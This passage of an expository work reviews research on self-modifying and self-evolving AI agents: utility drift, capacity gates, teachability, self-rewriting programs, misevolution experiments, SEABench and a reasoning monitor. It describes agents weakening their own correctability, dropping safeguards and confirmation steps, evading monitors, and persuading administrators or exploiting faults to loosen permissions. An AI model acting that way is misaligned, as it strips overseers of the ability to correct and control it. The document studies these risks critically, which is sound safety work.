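Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case and do not claim that every such agent will do this badly. In their example, every failure falls where discounting makes it look small. Random mistakes would be unlikely to follow that pattern, and Tětek and colleagues call for a probabilistic analysis to find out what usually happens. An agent that knew about its own flaw would not necessarily do better, because its reasoning about the flaw would also be flawed.

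Tětek and colleagues model an agent that can modify itself in any way at any time, and whose utility function neither rewards nor punishes modification itself. Real systems can usually edit only some of their parts, but the researchers argue that a limited ability may become almost unlimited over a long time, because an agent can also change itself indirectly by influencing its operator or exploiting hardware faults.

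The model also leaves out correction by people. Exponential growth is dangerous over long stretches without correction, but frequent correction can keep the loss near its starting level. Suppose people restored the original policy every ten steps, and its choices were again within 0.01 of the best each time. With γ at 0.9, the possible loss would never rise above about 0.026.

An agent that cannot modify itself could decline in the same way. Its fixed policy can take account of how much time has passed, so it could act well for 66 steps and badly ever after while seeming nearly perfect at the start. Blaming self-modification for the decline therefore requires assuming that a fixed agent stays within ε of the best at every step, while a self-modifying agent need only do so at the beginning. The theorem doesn't include this assumption about where mistakes come from, though it is reasonable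 if the fixed agent runs the same decision procedure throughout and makes mistakes of the same size.

For a bounded system, a loss of value is also different from a rise in capability. The agent in the example ends up useless, which may leave it well inside the safe band. The result matters most if a system's limits depend on its goals. Suppose the laboratory assistant's utility function penalizes it for contacting anyone outside the laboratory. Today, the assistant could see almost no loss in an edit that would remove the penalty a year from now. Tests of its behaviour would reveal nothing wrong until then.

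### When an agent outgrows its evidence

An agent can also damage its own ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, divide what an agent can change about itself into five parts:

- its algorithm, meaning the procedure it learns by;
- its representation, meaning the range of rules it is able to learn;
- its architecture, meaning how information flows between its parts;
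- its substrate, meaning the computer and memory it runs on;
- its metacognition, meaning how it chooses and approves changes.

A coding agent might change several of these in an afternoon. It might start testing and repairing its programs instead of writing them in one pass, add a library of code templates, and revise its rule for deciding which changes to try. If it keeps every change that passes a set of tests it can see, it may end up doing well on those tests and little else.

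Whether this happens depends on capacity, a measure of how many patterns a family of rules can fit. Wang and colleagues measure capacity by VC dimension. Suppose each rule answers yes or no about points on a line. The family's VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points for which every possible yes-or-no labelling is matched by some rule in the family. Rules that answer yes above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can say yes to the lower of two points and no to the higher. Rules based on the sign of a polynomial of degree *d* have a VC dimension of *d* + 1.

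A family of rules that can fit any labels on 1,000 points can also fit random labels on them, so a good fit is no evidence that the chosen rule will be right about the next point. But if the family's VC dimension is finite, some number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a rule nearly as good as the best in the family. The same number is enough for any source of examples, as long as they are drawn independently and the source doesn't change.

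Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if one finite cap covers all the models it could reach, pooled into a single family. Capping each family separately is not enough. For example, a family with only one rule in it has capacity zero, since one rule cannot give two answers about the same point. But an agent that can move freely among all such families can choose any rule at all, and the capacity of the pool is infinite. (The appendix to the paper still puts the cap on each family separately, and its proof works only because it also assumes that they all fit inside one capped family.)

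The agent's own incentives may push it past the cap. For example, a learner might raise the degree of its polynomials whenever this increases its immediate utility. If utility depends on how well the learner fits the data at hand, each increase can look like progress while the learner loses the ability to tell patterns from noise. Wang and colleagues call this the utility-learning tension. To prove that capacity will grow forever, they assume a utility function that also rewards capacity for its own sake, which few designers would choose. Without that reward, a learner with a fixed set of examples would stop once it fitted them perfectly, but by then it might already have far too much capacity for that data.

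Changes to the other parts matter mainly if they enlarge the family of reachable rules. A better training procedure cannot make a family with infinite capacity learnable. Moving to a weaker machine can make learning impossible even when the capacity is 1, because a machine with a fixed number of memory states cannot store an arbitrarily large cut-off.

### The Two-Gate rule

To stay on the safe side of this boundary, Wang and colleagues propose a rule for accepting or rejecting each edit. The learner trains on one set of data and keeps a separate validation set for testing. An edit must pass two gates:

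- Validation gate: the edit must lower the error on the validation set by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here ε_V is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the improvement required.
- Capacity gate: every rule the edited learner could represent must belong to a family that was chosen before anyone looked at the validation data. The capacity of that family must not exceed a cap, *K*, suited to the amount of training data.

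The allowance is 2ε_V because the measured errors of the old and new versions may each be off by up to ε_V, in opposite directions. With high probability, each accepted edit therefore lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits the number of edits. If the learner starts with an error of 30 percent, the best rule in the family has an error of 10 percent, and τ is 2 percentage points, the gates can accept at most ten edits.

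The allowance can be too large to be practical. It grows with √((*K* + ln(1/δ))/*n*), where *n* is the size of the validation set and δ is the accepted chance of failure. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues train a learner on artificial data with 35 percent of the labels flipped at random, and let it raise the degree of its polynomials step by step to 30. The validation set has 60 examples, *K* is 31 and δ is 0.05, so the square root is about 0.75. If the allowance were that large, no edit could pass the Two-Gate rule. The experiment uses a multiplier of 0.10, which reduces the allowance to about 0.075, but the guarantee holds only if the multiplier is large enough for the theorem.

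This experiment is also a poor test of the capacity gate. If capacity is the degree plus one, as in the polynomial example, a cap of 31 allows every degree up to 30, so the gate would have had nothing to reject.

Another experiment keeps the family of rules fixed and varies how long the learner trains. The researchers add up the sizes of all its training steps, a total they call step mass. They stop one learner when this total exceeds 2.5 and let another train for all 50,000 steps. Another of their papers, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), reports results from a similar comparison. Accuracy on familiar data was almost the same, at 91.7 percent for the learner that stopped early and 91.5 percent for the other. The gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the learner that stopped early and 0.058 for the other. That difference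 of 0.028 is smaller than the reported spreads of 0.034 and 0.037, so the results fit the theory but don't give it much support.

### Learning well is not the same as being safe

The theorem's guarantee of learning does not ensure safety, because a system that reliably learns to design poisons satisfies every condition of the theorem. Low capacity also doesn't imply low capability. A family containing a single rule has capacity zero, even if that rule picks out lethal molecules without fail.

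The Two-Gate rule may even move a system toward the upper edge of the safe band, because each edit it accepts makes the system better at its task. If the laboratory assistant's task is predicting how molecules affect the body, each accepted edit also makes it better at predicting which ones are toxic. The capacity cap would prevent a dangerous level of skill only if someone had shown that no rule in the permitted family was dangerous. This would be very hard for a large neural network, whose family of possible rules is enormous. For one common type of network, the ceiling on capacity that Wang and colleagues mention grows slightly faster than the number of weights. With billions of weights, such a ceiling would be little help in predicting what the network will learn from realistic amounts of data.

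In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property*, Wang and colleagues try to connect learning with safety through a property they call teachability. A system is teachable if, after any sequence of self-modifications it may make, it can still take in corrections from people and apply them to new cases. Passing a behavioural test today does not show that a system is teachable, because it can keep behaving well while becoming harder to correct.

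They describe three ways this could happen. An agent might simplify its representation until it loses the concepts that corrections rely on, such as consent or deception. It might change its learning procedure so that corrections count for less and less while task rewards count as much as before. Or it might adopt a rule that rejects any edit likely to make the agent easier to correct. An agent could do any of these without being hostile, because if corrections lower its expected utility, an edit that weakens them can look like an improvement.

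People usually have few corrections to give, so a learner with a great deal of capacity can memorize them as special cases and leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged. This is plausible, and Wang and colleagues point to research showing that neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn from new experience. But their theorem doesn't establish it, because the theorem concerns independent examples from an unchanging source, whereas people choose corrections deliberately, often because the situation has changed.

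Wang and colleagues' experiment on this point, which they rightly present as a toy study, is also weak. They gave the same correction to learners that had trained for different lengths of time, then measured the improvement on similar cases held back from training. The learner that stopped early improved by 0.0050 (spread 0.0039), and the one that trained longest improved by 0.0044 (spread 0.0033). These averages do not show a reliable difference, though a run-by-run comparison might. The learners also did not choose to modify themselves; they only trained for different lengths of time.

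Another drawback of teachability for bounded systems is that one that learns readily from corrections may also learn readily from anyone else, including someone who wants it to do harm. Being unable to learn anything new makes a system unteachable, but it also makes its capability profile less likely to rise. Teachability differs from interruptibility, because people can switch off a machine that ignores everything they tell it. Teachability is most valuable where a system has to keep learning and people expect to revise its limits as they find out more.

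### Can a program keep its own safety rule?

Wang and colleagues concede in both papers that the gates offer no protection if the agent can rewrite them. An agent that would gain from an edit the gates forbid would also gain from loosening the gates. Adding a rule to protect the gates leaves the same problem, unless the agent cannot change that rule or every change to it must meet the same conditions.

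In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) study programs that contain a full description of their own source code. In each round, such a program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result with an evaluator, and passes the score and the code to a modifier, which writes the version that runs in the next round. They argue that a program of this kind can reach every possible source code in a finite number of rounds.

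In their proof, the program goes through all possible texts in order, storing each one as data, until it reaches the text of the target program. It then replaces itself with that text. They also show how a program can replace the part that does the rewriting without breaking down halfway. It stores the new part as data, transfers control to it, and only then overwrites the old one.

If every text is reachable, so are texts without the safety rule. An evaluator that rejects such changes doesn't help, because it is part of the source code and the program can rewrite it too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no rule inside the program is secure against every possible sequence of changes. Unconditional protection has to come from something the program cannot rewrite, such as separate software, hardware or an institution.

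Taken literally, Zhang and colleagues' theorem is false. Under their definition, a program moves to its next version by running the evaluator and modifier it already has, but the proof replaces these with an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries every text. A program whose modifier always returns the code unchanged fits the definition but never reaches any other text. Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they remark that a stricter evaluator restricts the changes a system will actually make, though not those it could make in principle.

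A program can therefore preserve a rule that it could delete. If its modifier never changes the rule, the evaluator or itself, every later version will contain all three. But the designers would have to get this right the first time and make sure that no bug, user or intruder could alter the code another way. New code around the rule could also stop using it, so that the rule remained in the program but no longer had any effect.

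Zhang and colleagues also prove that no evaluator can decide, for every possible program, whether the program meets a given standard of performance. An evaluator of self-improvements can still be safe if it rejects every change it cannot prove acceptable. The system would then miss some good changes, which is a reasonable tradeoff if it is meant to stay within limits.

The other main premise is that the program can rewrite all of itself. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models can do this. One of their examples, Gödel Agent, can rewrite the code that directs its language model but not the model itself. When a system can change only some of its parts, its designers can put the safety rule in a part it cannot change. For example, an agent may be able to edit its notes and tools while the operating system prevents it from changing its list of permissions.

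The practical advice still holds despite these objections. A rule that a system can delete is only as dependable as the system's reasons for keeping it, and the results of Tětek and colleagues show how a slightly imperfect agent could discard such a rule while seeing little loss. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that human and institutional oversight is currently the only suitable outside boundary. That doesn't follow from their proof, because a read-only disk would also meet its requirements.

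Rules must be outside the program to be protected in this way, but that alone does not ensure their protection. An assistant that cannot edit its list of permissions might still persuade the administrator to edit it, or find a fault in the software that guards it. The laboratory assistant's lack of skill at persuasion and escape therefore also helps protect these rules, as long as its capabilities stay low.

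## What happens when agents update their own weights, memory and tools?

A self-evolving agent is an AI agent built to change itself as it works. It attempts a task, rewrites part of itself in response to feedback, and keeps the changes for the next task. Such agents already exist, and most get better at their tasks. Researchers have found that they often also become less careful, even when nobody attacks them or asks for the change.

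Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe the cycle with a short formula. An agent θ has four parts that can change: its language model, its memory, its tools, and its workflow, which is the sequence of steps it follows. On task *i* it leaves a record of its actions, τᵢ, and receives feedback, rᵢ. An update rule *f* then produces the next version:

θᵢ₊₁ = *f*(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ).

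Designers choose *f* to maximize the agent's performance over many tasks. Nothing in the cycle maintains safety unless they count it as part of performance. The changes also last, so a misleading note in memory or a faulty tool can affect every later task that uses it, whereas a mistake in an ordinary chat usually ends with the conversation.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach for practical AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces proof with testing. The system starts with one coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the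 new version on programming tasks. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of earlier versions, and the system picks the next version to modify from that archive. It favors versions with high scores and few descendants, but it can also pick poor ones, because they sometimes lead to better versions later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools, and had started making several attempts at a task and letting a model choose the best. In a comparison run where the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon slowed. The later agents had evidently become better at improving agents, as well as at the coding tasks.

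The underlying model's weights stayed frozen, so the whole gain came from the scaffold. The gain also carried over to a stronger model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in the original agent and 59.5 percent in the evolved agent. Measuring the newer model's margin with the original scaffold would have missed most of what the model could do.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, and the agents could not edit the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. The researchers report no evidence of harmful behaviour, but warn that repeated self-modification to raise a benchmark score could introduce weaknesses the benchmark doesn't test for, and amplify them from one generation to the next while the code becomes harder to understand.

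Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. The agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) can also modify their own improvement procedure, and the paper warns that such systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), in which agents share their experience, raises the possibility of patches so tangled that nobody fully understands the result. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its tools while working on a task, which leaves less chance to review changes between versions. Safety testing has not kept up with these developments. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for example, kept its agents off the network but included no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents.

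### Passing an out-of-date test

An archive stores old test results along with old programs, and the results can stop being valid. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that control what users may do. The models were supposed to make the programs more efficient or clearer without allowing any unauthorized actions.

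Suppose a program checks a user's permission before every action. An editor can make it faster by storing the result and checking again only when the user's access token changes. This works until the service lets one user delegate permission to another. The first user can then withdraw the permission without changing the second user's token, and the faster program keeps allowing actions it should block.

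The edited programs had passed every test when the researchers introduced new rules of this kind. The researchers then followed 48 lines of descent, using archive and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called OpenEvolve. In 22 of them, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of its old high score, even though the archive also contained a correct one. Rescoring the archives under the new rules reduced that number to zero on the main tests and to 3 on a separate set. All 22 unsafe programs came from GPT-5.6 Sol and none from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so how often this happens depends heavily on which model does the editing.

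Even with up-to-date tests, a system needs a safe program to fall back on. A common rule keeps the current program running when every proposed replacement fails. In 14 cases the current program and both replacements failed, so this rule left an unsafe program in use. Returning to the original program, which was slower but correct, fixed all 14. When the system used full testing, or returned to any earlier version that passed the current tests, the final programs were correct and still needed over 43 percent fewer resources to run, not counting the tests.

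### A model that writes its own lessons

An agent can also change its own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write its own training data, using a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes notes on its implications, and a short round of fine-tuning on these notes updates its weights. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Notes that lead to better answers earn a reward, so the model learns to write notes that it learns well from.

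Fine-tuning on the passage alone gave 33.5 percent correct answers, and adding SEAL's notes raised this to 47.0 percent. That was slightly higher than the result with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In another experiment, a small model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 percent after it learned to choose them well. That test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

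When Zweiger and colleagues applied many updates in a row, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because each update changes weights that earlier learning also depends on. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that checks each update for forgetting before accepting it, but the gate protects only the abilities it tests. Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests, and a reading comprehension test would not detect the loss of that behavior.

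### Four ways to misevolve

Shao and colleagues tested all four parts of the agent to measure such losses. They use the word "misevolution" for self-evolution that goes wrong in ways nobody intended.

Shao and colleagues examined several systems that had trained their own models. One of these, Absolute-Zero, invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model trained on its own data gave fewer safe responses afterwards, even when that data contained nothing harmful. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models this way for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The share of safe responses declined gradually. One of the two was a base model, which normally has not yet had safety training, so self-training may reduce whatever caution a model learned from its original data. Another agent, which operates a computer, lost its habit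 of avoiding phishing sites after training itself on tasks it had failed.

Memory had a larger effect, even with the weights unchanged. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software repairs and saved the strategies that had helped. Its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4 percent before the repairs to 54.4 percent with those strategies in memory. The share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, and in the remaining 25 percent it neither refused nor succeeded. Because the original agent refused almost everything, the test does not show whether the agent also became better at writing malware.

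In another memory experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote misleading histories by hand and gave them to seven leading models. For example, a medical agent was given records in which reassurance earned good ratings, and it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8 percent of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Because the histories were written by hand, this figure doesn't measure how often agents' real experience would mislead them. In a simulation where the memories built up naturally, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and by round 60 had begun giving refunds too freely. A monthly review could easily miss a change this sudden.

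To test the effect of keeping tools, the researchers gave agents pairs of similar tasks. An agent might first write a tool to unpack an ordinary compressed file, and then have to unpack one designed to place files outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly. The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76 percent, but that is the result for the worst model, GPT-4o. The researchers did not compare these agents with ones that wrote new code for the second task. Agents writing new code might well have made the same mistakes, so the experiment does not show how much of the danger comes from keeping tools.

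The same agents also rarely rejected unsafe tools made by other people. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, even the model that refused most often rejected only 7.3 percent of the copies.

The workflow experiment began with an agent that answered coding questions in a single step. After a 20-round search for a better procedure, an optimizer chose one that makes three attempts and combines them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. Making three attempts may explain most of this drop, because the step that picks an answer tends to choose a detailed one over a refusal. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3 percent of the time, all three refuse only 4.8 percent of the time (0.363 cubed). Attempts at the same request are not independent, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests how a workflow can become less safe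 even when none of its parts has changed.

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each part:

| What the agent changes | Remedy | Measure | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safety training after self-training | Safe responses | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Instruction to treat memories as references, not rules | Refusals | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Instruction to check outside code before adopting it | Refusals, Qwen3-235B | 7.3% | 69.0% |
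| Workflow | Safety instruction where the attempts are combined | Refusals | 5.6% | 13.1% |

All four helped, but none restored the lost caution completely, and even the best left almost a third of the malicious projects undetected.

### The right habit in the wrong place

To learn whether self-evolution caused a failure, researchers need to know what the same agent would have done without it. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each evolving agent with a copy that could not change itself. The benchmark simulates a personal assistant with access to one fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Preparing for a medical appointment may require combining several of these sources. An agent that learns to combine them for every task could later send medical details to an employer who only asked about a date.

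SEABench has 48 sequences of tasks, one for each combination of three parts the agent may rewrite, four areas of life and four kinds of harm. The three parts are its controller files (which hold its standing instructions), its memory procedures, and its tools and skills. In each sequence, the agent first does five tasks that reward efficiency or completeness, and may update itself after each one. The researchers then switch off updating and give both agents five new tasks, which they can complete safely.

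Across three models, the evolving agents completed 47.2 percent of the later tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for their partners. Completion improved by 2.5 to 33.8 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and rewritable part. In the ninth, where Kimi K2.5 rewrote its tools, completion fell by 12.5 points because the new tools worked badly outside the tasks it had made them for.

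The evolving agents failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, or 43.9 percent, and their partners failed none. The failure rate was 60.8 percent for Kimi K2.5, 40.8 percent for Grok 4.3 and 30.0 percent for GPT 5.6 Luna. Kimi often turned a shortcut from one task into a general assumption, while Grok more often kept its explicit safeguards. Tools and skills led to failure most often, at 55.8 percent, compared with 38.8 percent for controller files and 37.1 percent for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked it to. In the controller files, a new rule beginning with "always" could override the safety instructions at the top.

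These percentages come from a search for failures, so they don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. For each sequence, Das and colleagues started with 12 possible learning tasks and 12 possible safety tests. They kept five learning tasks that led the agent to update the intended part, and five safety tests that the non-evolving agent passed. A language model then rewrote the tasks one at a time, up to five times each, looking for versions in which the evolving agent failed and the non-evolving agent did not. The non-evolving agents' perfect record is therefore largely a result of selection, and the 43.9 percent measures how often the search succeeded.

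A fairer comparison counts every version of every task that the search tried. The evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2 percent), and the non-evolving agents failed 833 (24.3 percent). Self-evolution raised the number of failures by about a third, but most of the risk was present without it. Even this comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the search targeted cases where only the evolving agent failed. Das and colleagues report extremely small p-values for the difference, but their tests treat the versions as independent when many are rewrites of one another.

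### Reading the agent's reasoning

Das and colleagues also examined the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 writes out before it acts. They tracked whether the agent dealt with each risky element, such as an unsupported claim or a private detail, before settling on a plan. The evolving agents left 46.6 percent of these risks unresolved, compared with 27.8 percent for the non-evolving agents.

One remedy based on this is a two-step monitor. A statistical classifier looks for reasoning in which a risk seems to persist, and a language model then checks whether that reasoning is likely to lead to harm. If so, the monitor blocks the output. On test cases it had not seen, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9 percent) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7 percent).

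Over 40 percent of these test cases were harmful. The share would be lower in ordinary use, so the false alarms would matter more there. If only 1 output in 100 were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 14 false alarms for every harmful output it stopped.

The monitor was also least effective when the agent had rewritten its tools, which is where SEABench found the most failures. It stopped only 54.8 percent of harmful outputs in those cases, compared with about 90 percent when the agent had rewritten its controller files or memory. An agent's reasoning about calling a tool can be harmless even when the tool's code is faulty. Das and colleagues conclude that outputs need checking as well as reasoning. Owners can use the monitor only if they can read the agent's reasoning, and Grok 4.3's reasoning is encrypted.

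### Must a closed society of agents become unsafe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents cannot keep evolving, stay isolated from people and remain safe all at the same time. This is a much stronger claim than saying that self-evolving agents often become less safe.

They represent ideal behaviour as a probability distribution π\* over everything a model could write. The agents' actual distribution in round *t* is Pₜ, and the danger is the gap between the two, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

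D(π\*‖Pₜ) = Σ π\*(z) log[π\*(z)/Pₜ(z)].

The sum runs over every possible text *z*. It becomes large when the agents rarely write things that an ideal system would write often.

In each round the agents write *N* texts and train only on those. A kind of response with probability *p* is missing from the sample with probability (1 − *p*)^N. If the agents give a certain safe answer once in 10,000 texts, a sample of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of not containing it. When the answer is missing, training does nothing to preserve it, so it may become rarer and more likely to be missing next time.

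Safety could plausibly erode this way, but the mathematics does not show that it always will. Wang, Li and colleagues assume that important safe responses have already become rare, and that a response becomes rarer whenever the sample contains neither it nor anything similar. Their more general result is that isolated agents cannot gain information about π\*, but the agents might still keep what they have. They formally conclude only that isolated evolution "typically" degrades safety. The divergence also grows if the agents give the same few harmless answers to everything, which makes them less useful but no more dangerous.

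The impossibility result also requires strict isolation. One proposed remedy is a filter that screens the agents' texts against fixed safety rules before the agents train on them. If this filter counts as outside contact, a society of agents can stop being isolated without any person watching it, and the result no longer applies.

Part of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents there invented a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote scriptures for it, joined in a thread about destroying human civilization, and proposed a compact symbolic language that people would find hard to read. The religion could have been role-play. Wang, Li and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not say how common they were. They also do not show that the agents were cut off from people or trained on one another's posts, as the theory requires.

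Their experiment is closer to the theory. They let agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small model, evolve for 20 rounds, either by training on questions they set one another or by storing summaries of their conversations. The agents then faced 50 harmful requests with added text designed to defeat refusals. In the group that trained, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale of 1 to 5. In the group that stored summaries, harmfulness rose more slowly, but accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell more. These results agree with those of Shao and colleagues on self-training and memory. But the experiment tested only two methods on one small model, whose answers were already quite harmful at the start, so it cannot support a law about all agent societies.

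### Changes that outrun observation

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) argues more modestly, and without relying on isolation, that of the layers of an agent that can change, those that matter most to its behaviour tend to be the hardest to inspect. It lists five layers: the original training, the later safety training, the agent's written description of itself, its memory, and any changes it makes to its weights. Anyone can read the self-description and undo an edit to it. A reviewer can read the memory too, but cannot easily tell how it will affect later decisions. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about changed weights except by observing the agent's behaviour. Many small updates, each reasonable by itself, can therefore add up to behaviour that nobody approved.

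Tallam gives each layer a score for how hard it is to govern:

*g* = μ*c*(1 − *r*)/(*o* + 0.05).

Here μ is how fast the layer changes, *c* is how strongly it affects everything else, *r* is how easily people can reverse a change, and *o* is how easily they can observe one. Tallam's values, which are illustrative rather than measured, give 0.02 for the self-description, 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for weights. These results show why a layer that changes constantly may need less attention than one that changes rarely but is hard to observe.

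In a small experiment, Tallam rewrote an agent's self-description to make the agent decisive and brief, let it build up memories in that style, and then undid only the visible change by restoring the original description. Another model rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the new style. The rating was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 after the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the description was restored. So 68 percent of the change remained ((5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0)).

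The figure is less alarming than it looks, because Tallam deliberately left the memories in place. The models keep nothing between calls, so restoring the description and clearing the memory would give the model the same input as before. In a follow-up with two other models, the answers again differed greatly from the originals after the description was restored. But the added memories were general technical questions and answers, and Tallam acknowledges that almost any extra text might have changed the answers as much. The practical lesson is to save copies of every part that can change and restore them together. Owners who restore these copies lose anything useful the agent has learned since they were saved, which gives them a reason to delay.

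SEABench complicates the argument that hidden layers are the most dangerous. Tools led to the most failures, even though they are not one of Tallam's five layers and their code is as easy to read as a self-description. An agent that constantly writes tools can produce far more code than anyone will check.

### Less careful or more capable?

None of these safety experiments tests whether an agent has become more capable of causing a catastrophe. They measure refusals, privacy leaks, unauthorized actions and insecure code. An assistant that sends health records to an employer has done real harm, but it is no closer to being able to design a pathogen. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its programming score by modifying itself without changing its weights, but it is still unknown whether dangerous skills can grow in the same way.

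Finding out would take a different kind of experiment. Researchers could let an agent evolve for months on useful work and regularly test it for dangerous capabilities, with its accumulated memory and tools in place and its refusals removed. Comparing the agent with a non-evolving copy, as in SEABench, would show how much of any change came from self-evolution. The regular tests, like those in the 200-step training run, would show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

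A system whose safety depends on people being able to stop it can still go out of bounds if it becomes less cautious. In SEABench, some agents turned a user's wish for speed into standing permission to skip confirmation. If the laboratory assistant waits for approval before each experiment only because its own instructions tell it to, a similar update could make it stop waiting, even if its capabilities stay the same.

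## Can learning lift a system past its limits?

The laboratory assistant is safe partly because it is good at chemistry and bad at persuasion. Suppose it runs thousands of experiments and becomes much better at chemistry. The added skill may be dangerous by itself, and learning chemistry may also improve abilities that the designers wanted to keep weak. A system with a spiked profile stays bounded only if its weak abilities stay weak as its strong ones grow, and researchers disagree about whether that will happen.

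### Learning and competence

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a machine can do its job without learning from it. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Learning and performance go together in people, but a drug that stopped an expert from forming long-term memories would leave the expertise intact. Software developers routinely separate the two. They can gather the experience of many copies of a program, train a better version centrally, test it, and release it in a form that can then stay unchanged.

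If designers switch learning off, the internal causes of drift largely disappear. That leaves only upgrades, and people can test each one before installing it. Drexler adds that even an extremely capable service need not be able to develop new services, because a separate system can do that work.

An assistant with frozen weights repeats its mistakes until the next release, so its owners have a reason to let it learn on the job. Freezing the weights is also not enough to keep a system's behaviour from changing if it keeps notes. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent whose behaviour changed a great deal through memory alone.

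### Where a system keeps what it learns

Continual learning is learning that continues after a system's original training, as its tasks and the facts change. A language model can store what it learns in its weights or outside them, in instructions and notes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, some of each kind, on one small model, Qwen3-8B.

In the first experiment, the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions after reviewing its attempts. It improved performance on the financial questions by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of this gain disappeared once the model moved on to biology. Another method, SDFT, trains the model's weights while keeping the model close to its earlier answers. SDFT was the only method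 to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

SDFT did badly when facts changed. The researchers trained the model on facts that Wikipedia editors had revised between November 2025 and February 2026, and its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a third experiment, a larger model kept a file of advice drawn from its past attempts to operate an email program. The file raised the share of three-step tasks it completed from 32.4 to 46.5 percent, without any change to its weights.

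Forgetting may not reliably keep a system within its limits, even though new skills push out old ones. Nobody chose which skills these methods would erase, and the lost skills can include useful ones or safeguards. A larger model might also forget less.

Developers usually adapt deployed language models without changing their weights, by giving them documents to search, stored memories and better instructions. Retraining all the weights costs too much to do often, so in 2026 most learning that changes the weights still takes place at the developer, between releases. Drexler's separation describes the models in most products fairly well, but not the joint systems around them, many of which learn from use.

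### Does general ability spread?

Some alignment researchers expect that a system's weak abilities will not stay weak once it can reason generally. They compare general intelligence to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program if it has enough memory. A machine either has this property or lacks it. To invent a new field of mathematics, a system must form concepts that nobody gave it and plan with them. They argue that a system that can do this can also form the concepts it needs to deceive people. If designers removed its skill at persuasion, it could work the skill out again when it became useful. On this view, nobody can build a system that is brilliant at science but incapable of scheming, so the upper part of the safe band is empty.

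People are evidence against the strongest form of this argument. Brilliant mathematicians have whatever general machinery humans have, yet many are poor at manipulating others. Defenders can reply that these mathematicians could learn to do it with enough time and motivation. That may be true, but a system that needs years of practice to become persuasive is not persuasive yet, and its owners could notice it practicing.

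Other writers expect flaws outside a system's field to persist, because training removes errors that hurt performance on the task but creates no pressure to remove others. Bobby Fischer, the world chess champion, believed in wild conspiracy theories that did not hurt his chess. This argument is good for a program trained only on molecules but weaker for general-purpose models, because customers want the same model to write software, plan projects, negotiate and find security holes. The training of such a model leaves out few fields and covers many of the skills a dangerous system would need.

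### Training on mathematics alone

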